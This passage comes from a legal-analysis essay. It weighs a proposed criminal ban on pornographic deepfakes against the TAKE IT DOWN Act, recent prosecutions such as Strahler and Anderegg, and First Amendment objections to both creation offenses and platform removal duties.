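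Prosecutors described his conduct when he pleaded guilty in April (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). Between December 2024 and June 2025, he harassed at least six women with messages that included real and AI-generated nude images. He made a video depicting one woman having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He left voicemails threatening rape, and his threats mentioned the victims' home addresses. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. The Act took effect on May 19, 2025, so the forgery count can cover only what he published in the few weeks before his arrest that June.

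Strahler's case is consistent with Delfino's claim that older laws were inadequate, because he repeatedly threatened violence, which she said those laws were built to punish. Othello posted one video and threatened nobody. But Strahler's case shows that federal prosecutors could already seek long sentences for some of the worst offenders. Likewise, in an Iowa case from the same summer, Jack Erselius was sentenced to 15 years for receiving child pornography and 11 counts of cyberstalking after making AI-generated images of real girls, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).

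Local police had less success with Strahler. They questioned him two days after the first victim came forward, and he admitted sending the messages. But he faced only minor charges, and he was harassing her again within three months. The harassment ended only after the police referred the case to the FBI. That outcome supports Delfino's argument for federal involvement.

His guilty plea also left the Act's definition of a digital forgery untested. The first victim told police that the AI images looked "glossy and mismatched" and that the body did not resemble hers. A defendant who went to trial could argue that such images were distinguishable from real ones and so not digital forgeries.

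Two New York prosecutions are a better test of whether the Act fills the gap Delfino identified. In May 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against a 51-year-old man from New Jersey and a 20-year-old from Texas. They accuse the older man of posting AI-generated videos of famous women on a page that received at least 2.1 million visits. The younger man allegedly posted about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, with some images made from high school yearbook pictures. As Beck describes the cases, both men posted images but did not threaten or stalk anyone, so the older laws would have been much harder to use.

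All three defendants were accused of targeting many victims. Beck doubts the Act will do as much about isolated cases, in which a former boyfriend or classmate makes a few images of one person. Othello is that kind of offender, and a federal prosecutor might still decline to charge him.

The Justice Department has also used the Act to seize websites, which Delfino's draft has no clause for. In June 2026 it announced the seizure of CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published fake sexual images of politicians, journalists, athletes and other famous women. Italian authorities had alerted the United States to the sites, and French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run them. Dutch authorities, rather than U.S. authorities, took down the Netherlands-based website where Strahler posted images of one victim and her mother. They did so in May 2026, after a CNN investigation.

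## Does her answer to the free-speech objection hold?

Delfino's answer is fairly convincing as a defense of banning the distribution of pornographic deepfakes, but weak as a defense of banning people from making and keeping them. Two of her three replies to the free-speech objection do not fit the statute she drafted.

### The objection

The First Amendment generally bars the government from restricting speech because of its content. A law that does so must normally pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A ban on pornographic deepfakes depends on what the video shows, so a court would probably start with strict scrutiny.

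The fact that the video is false isn't enough to answer the free-speech objection. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act in the case of a California water board member who had lied about holding the Medal of Honor. Delfino cites the case for the rule that the First Amendment protects false speech, but the ruling was narrower. The lead opinion distinguished lies that cause a legally recognized harm, such as fraud and defamation. Othello's video hurts Desdemona, while Alvarez's lie hurt nobody in particular. The case is therefore a smaller obstacle than Delfino supposed, though her draft would fit the ruling better if prosecutors had to prove harm.

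### The public-concern exception

Only one of her replies, the exception for matters of public concern, appears in the draft. It has legal value because speech on purely private matters gets less protection. In People v. Austin (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on that distinction when it upheld the state's revenge porn law under a more lenient test than strict scrutiny.

The exception's scope is less clear. Someone who posts a fake sex video of a senator could argue that anything about a senator's character "touches upon" public concern. A judge would probably reject this argument because the video reveals nothing true about her, but the draft includes no guidance on this. The definition of a deepfake gives satirists some extra protection because it excludes fakes that no reasonable viewer would believe. This deception test makes the law easier to defend, though it may also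 let Othello escape by labeling his video.

### Obscenity

Delfino also suggested defining the banned material as obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Under Miller v. California (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex;
- it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and
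- taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

She thought a law written within those limits "could likely survive a First Amendment challenge". She is probably right, but her draft contains none of the three conditions. It covers any deepfake in which the genitals or a female nipple are visible, and the Supreme Court held in Jenkins v. Georgia (1974) that nudity alone is not obscene. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography partly because Congress had not tried to follow Miller.

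Rewriting the draft to follow Miller would make it safer but much less useful. Federal law already forbids distributing obscene material online, so the new crime would add little. Consent is also irrelevant under the Miller test. If the original film is not obscene, swapping in Desdemona's face does not make it more explicit. In State v. VanBuren, Vermont's highest court refused to treat revenge porn as a category of obscenity because revenge porn laws and obscenity laws serve different purposes.

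### Privacy, and what might replace it

In a footnote, Delfino notes that criminal laws already protect medical and financial privacy and punish trespass and voyeurism. If those laws are compatible with the First Amendment, she argues, a law against pornographic deepfakes should be too. But those existing laws protect real information and real places. A few pages earlier, Delfino wrote that neither victim "would ever have an expectation of privacy in the deepfake", one of the reasons she gave that revenge porn laws could not help Desdemona. In her 2023 testimony to Maryland legislators, she repeated that "no one has a privacy concern at stake in a deepfake."

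This is a serious concession, because courts have upheld revenge porn laws largely on privacy grounds. The Vermont court in VanBuren and the Minnesota Supreme Court in State v. Casillas (2020) both applied strict scrutiny and found a compelling interest in protecting privacy. The Vermont court upheld the statute but dismissed the charge against VanBuren, because the state had not shown that the woman had a reasonable expectation of privacy in pictures she had sent to a man on Facebook.

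Delfino may have conceded too much. The legal scholar Danielle Citron uses "sexual privacy" to mean control over one's body and intimate identity, and she counts deepfake sex videos as violations of it even though they reveal no secret. A court could accept her view, but it would be extending rulings about real pictures.

Reputation is a more familiar basis. The law has long punished damaging falsehoods about identifiable people, and a convincing deepfake amounts to a false claim that Desdemona took part in a pornographic film. Its maker knows the claim is false, which meets the demanding standard that public figures must satisfy in defamation cases, though someone who merely shares the video may not know. But protecting reputation does little for the performer, whose body the video shows accurately, and nothing for Desdemona if no one else sees it.

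The remaining justification is consent and dignity, which Delfino stressed. She wrote that deepfakes violate the expectation that all sexual activity should rest on consent. This explains better than reputation why both women are victims and why a label does not cure the harm. But it is also the justification least tested in court, and the Supreme Court has often refused to let offense or hurt feelings justify a ban on speech. In her testimony, Delfino also argues from free speech. She describes a "silencing effect", in which victims withdraw from the internet and other public spaces, so a law against deepfakes may protect some people's speech as well as restrict other people's.

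By 2023 she was more cautious. She called the First Amendment "a significant challenge" to regulating deepfakes and told the legislators that a law would need "clause-by-clause, word-by-word" analysis to survive. She had a reason to stress the difficulty, because she was arguing for a task force at the time, but her own draft would have benefited from that analysis.

### Recklessness or intent to harm?

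Her compromise on the defendant's mental state has held up better. Civil-liberties groups had argued that a revenge porn law might be unconstitutional if it did not require intent to harm. In Austin, Bethany Austin's former fiancé had blamed her for their breakup, so she sent relatives and friends a letter giving her side, with nude pictures of the woman he had been seeing. If the law had required intent to harm, she could have argued that she wanted to defend herself, not to hurt the woman. The Illinois court upheld the law even though it required no such intent and covered people who merely should have known that there was no consent.

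Delfino's recklessness standard protects defendants more than that. It is also the standard the Supreme Court chose for criminal threats in Counterman v. Colorado (2023), where the justices thought recklessness left enough room for lawful speech. Neither case concerned deepfakes, and the Illinois law was limited to private images. Still, a court would be unlikely to strike down her draft for lacking an intent requirement.

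### Making a deepfake and keeping it

Her proposal to make creating a deepfake a crime is much harder to defend. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene films at home. On August 25, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit applied that rule to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The full opinion is in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

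Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children and sent some of the images to a minor on Instagram. The prosecutors conceded that none of the children in the images he was charged over are real. The court dismissed only the possession charge and kept the charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor.

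The government argued that such images could help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, feed the market for real abuse images and make crimes against real children harder to prove. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in Free Speech Coalition. They admitted to "some misgivings" about applying that ruling to today's technology, and two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for more guidance.

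If Othello keeps his video to himself, his case differs because Desdemona is a real person. In Osborne v. Ohio (1990), the Supreme Court let states punish people for possessing real child abuse images at home, because those laws protect the children shown rather than the viewer's morals. The court in Anderegg also noted that the Supreme Court did not decide in Free Speech Coalition whether the First Amendment protects altered pictures of real children, which "implicate the interests of real children". A prosecutor could argue that Desdemona has a similar interest in what others do with her face. But the rulings on child abuse images depend heavily on the special need to protect children, and the First Amendment protects most sexual images of consenting adults.

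Delfino's wording makes the prosecutor's job harder. Her draft refers to the harm that "distribution could cause", which is hard to connect to a video that Othello never means to show anyone. Her interstate commerce requirement would probably not help either. The government relied on such a requirement against Anderegg, and the court answered that it mainly establishes Congress's power to pass the law. Calling the video obscene would not solve the problem, since Stanley protected the private possession of obscene films.

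Delfino's proposal would punish making a deepfake, not possessing one, and Anderegg still faces a production charge. A prosecutor could cite both points in the proposal's defense, but the appeals court did not rule on that charge, and anyone who generates an image on a laptop then possesses it. The proposal would have been safer from a free-speech challenge if Delfino had kept the words in Sasse's bill that limited the creation offense to people who intend to distribute. But Othello could then keep his video without committing a crime, the result she wanted to avoid.

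### Objections to the federal crime

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not criminalize creating a deepfake without publishing it, so critics of its criminal provisions have concentrated on publication. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, Jess Miers argues that "public concern" is undefined and that prosecutors could use the crime against political satire. She also objects that reputational harm is enough for a conviction, whereas a public figure suing for defamation would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

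The vagueness complaint applies to Delfino's draft too, though her protection for reasonable mistakes would give a satirist more room. The defamation complaint is weaker against deepfakes than it looks, because the maker knows the image is false. Miers's example, an AI-generated video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, is a poor example of what the crime covers, because the video shows neither nudity nor sexual content in the sense the Act requires. It better illustrates what someone might wrongly ask a platform to remove.

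Miers doubts that the provisions on minors would survive Free Speech Coalition, because they cover synthetic images that only look real. But she acknowledges that the image must appear to show a specific, identifiable child. Such an image is closer to the altered pictures of real children, which the Court did not rule on, than to Anderegg's invented ones. Her concern about nudity is stronger, because the Act covers some images of minors that are not sexually explicit, and its limits depend on purposes it does not define, such as an intent to "humiliate" or "degrade".

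Goldman adds what he calls the Anthony Weiner problem, after the congressman who sent sexual pictures of himself to women. If the women could not publish the pictures, he could deny having sent them. This is a fair objection to punishing people who share real images, but it doesn't apply to deepfakes, which are not evidence of anything the person shown has done.

Other critics accept a federal crime in principle. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes Techdirt's Mike Masnick as saying that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against nonconsensual intimate imagery, supports criminal laws but could not support this bill. Another critic quoted there calls the crime's exceptions for public concern and consensual commercial pornography "appropriate" but objects that the removal rules lack them.

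### Objections to the removal duty

The removal duty has attracted far more opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that it could reach any intimate or sexual image and lacks safeguards against requests made in bad faith. The EFF overstates the duty's legal reach, since the image must meet the Act's definition and the person shown must not have consented to its publication. In practice, the duty may reach nearly as far as the EFF claims, because a platform often cannot check either condition within 48 hours.

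Goldman says that in that time a careful platform would have to find the image, decide whether it is intimate and whether it shows the person making the request, ask whether that person consented, consider any legal privilege, and repeat this for each copy. Deleting the image is much easier, so he expects a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a lawful image can have it removed by complaining.

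Miers and Goldman compare the duty unfavorably with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law under which copyright owners ask websites to remove material. Senders of copyright notices must declare under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act, and people can sue over knowingly false notices. The law also encourages platforms to restore material they removed by mistake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has none of these protections. People abuse the copyright system despite these protections. Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos* cites more than 30,000 false notices between June 2019 and January 2020.

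While the bill was before Congress, opponents warned in a coalition letter that large platforms would have to rely on automated filters, which often remove lawful speech (Center for Democracy & Technology [CDT], 2025). Gizmodo reported that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative thought the removal rules could even be "counter-productive for victims". Critics also feared selective enforcement, and President Trump gave them some reason for this fear when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". These were all predictions made before platforms had to comply in May 2026.

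Supporters answer that delay causes the harm. Senator Cruz said that quick removal spares victims "repeated trauma". Elliston Berry is a good example, since Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove a deepfake of her, according to the Free Speech Center's *Take It Down Act addressing nonconsensual deepfakes and revenge porn passes*. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, the National Network to End Domestic Violence notes that abusive partners use intimate images to coerce and retaliate, and that AI now puts even people who never took such a picture at risk. Meta also supported the bill.

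These are good reasons for a fast removal process, but they don't explain why the Act has no penalty for false requests or any way for a user to appeal. Congress could add both without making victims wait longer than 48 hours.

Delfino's draft has no removal process for a heckler to exploit, but a heckler could still get a video removed under it. A platform that leaves a video online after receiving a complaint might be committing a crime by distributing it "with reckless disregard". Miers raises a similar worry about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which leaves unclear whether a platform could be prosecuted for ignoring a request. Delfino's draft would have made that risk explicit. It also lacks the Act's protection for platforms that remove material in good faith, which the National Law Review says applies even if the material later proves to be legal. Goldman thinks this protection adds little,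 since platforms are rarely liable for removing things anyway.

Some critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act prefer the DEFIANCE Act. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, urges Congress to pass it. Fight for the Future, which joined EFF and other groups in a letter objecting to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, also campaigns for it. Their position is consistent, because a lawsuit targets the person who made or shared the deepfake, and a court decides whether that person is liable. But the First Amendment limits civil damages as well as criminal penalties, so a suit over a deepfake that nobody else has seen could raise some of the same problems as Delfino's creation offense.

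### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act is constitutional. Strahler pleaded guilty, so his conviction did not test it.

A related Minnesota law against "nudify" tools is already in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on July 29, 2026, three days before it was due to take effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the law was signed. xAI lost again in September, and Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes the court for holding the delay against the company a second time. Neither ruling is much evidence that the law is constitutional.

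Techdirt argues that the Minnesota law is too broad because it covers images of the inner thigh and applies even when the person shown has consented. It also says legislators had a better model because the state's supreme court had already shown, presumably in Casillas, how such a law could pass strict scrutiny. Delfino's draft avoids both faults because it requires a lack of consent and covers a narrower range of images.
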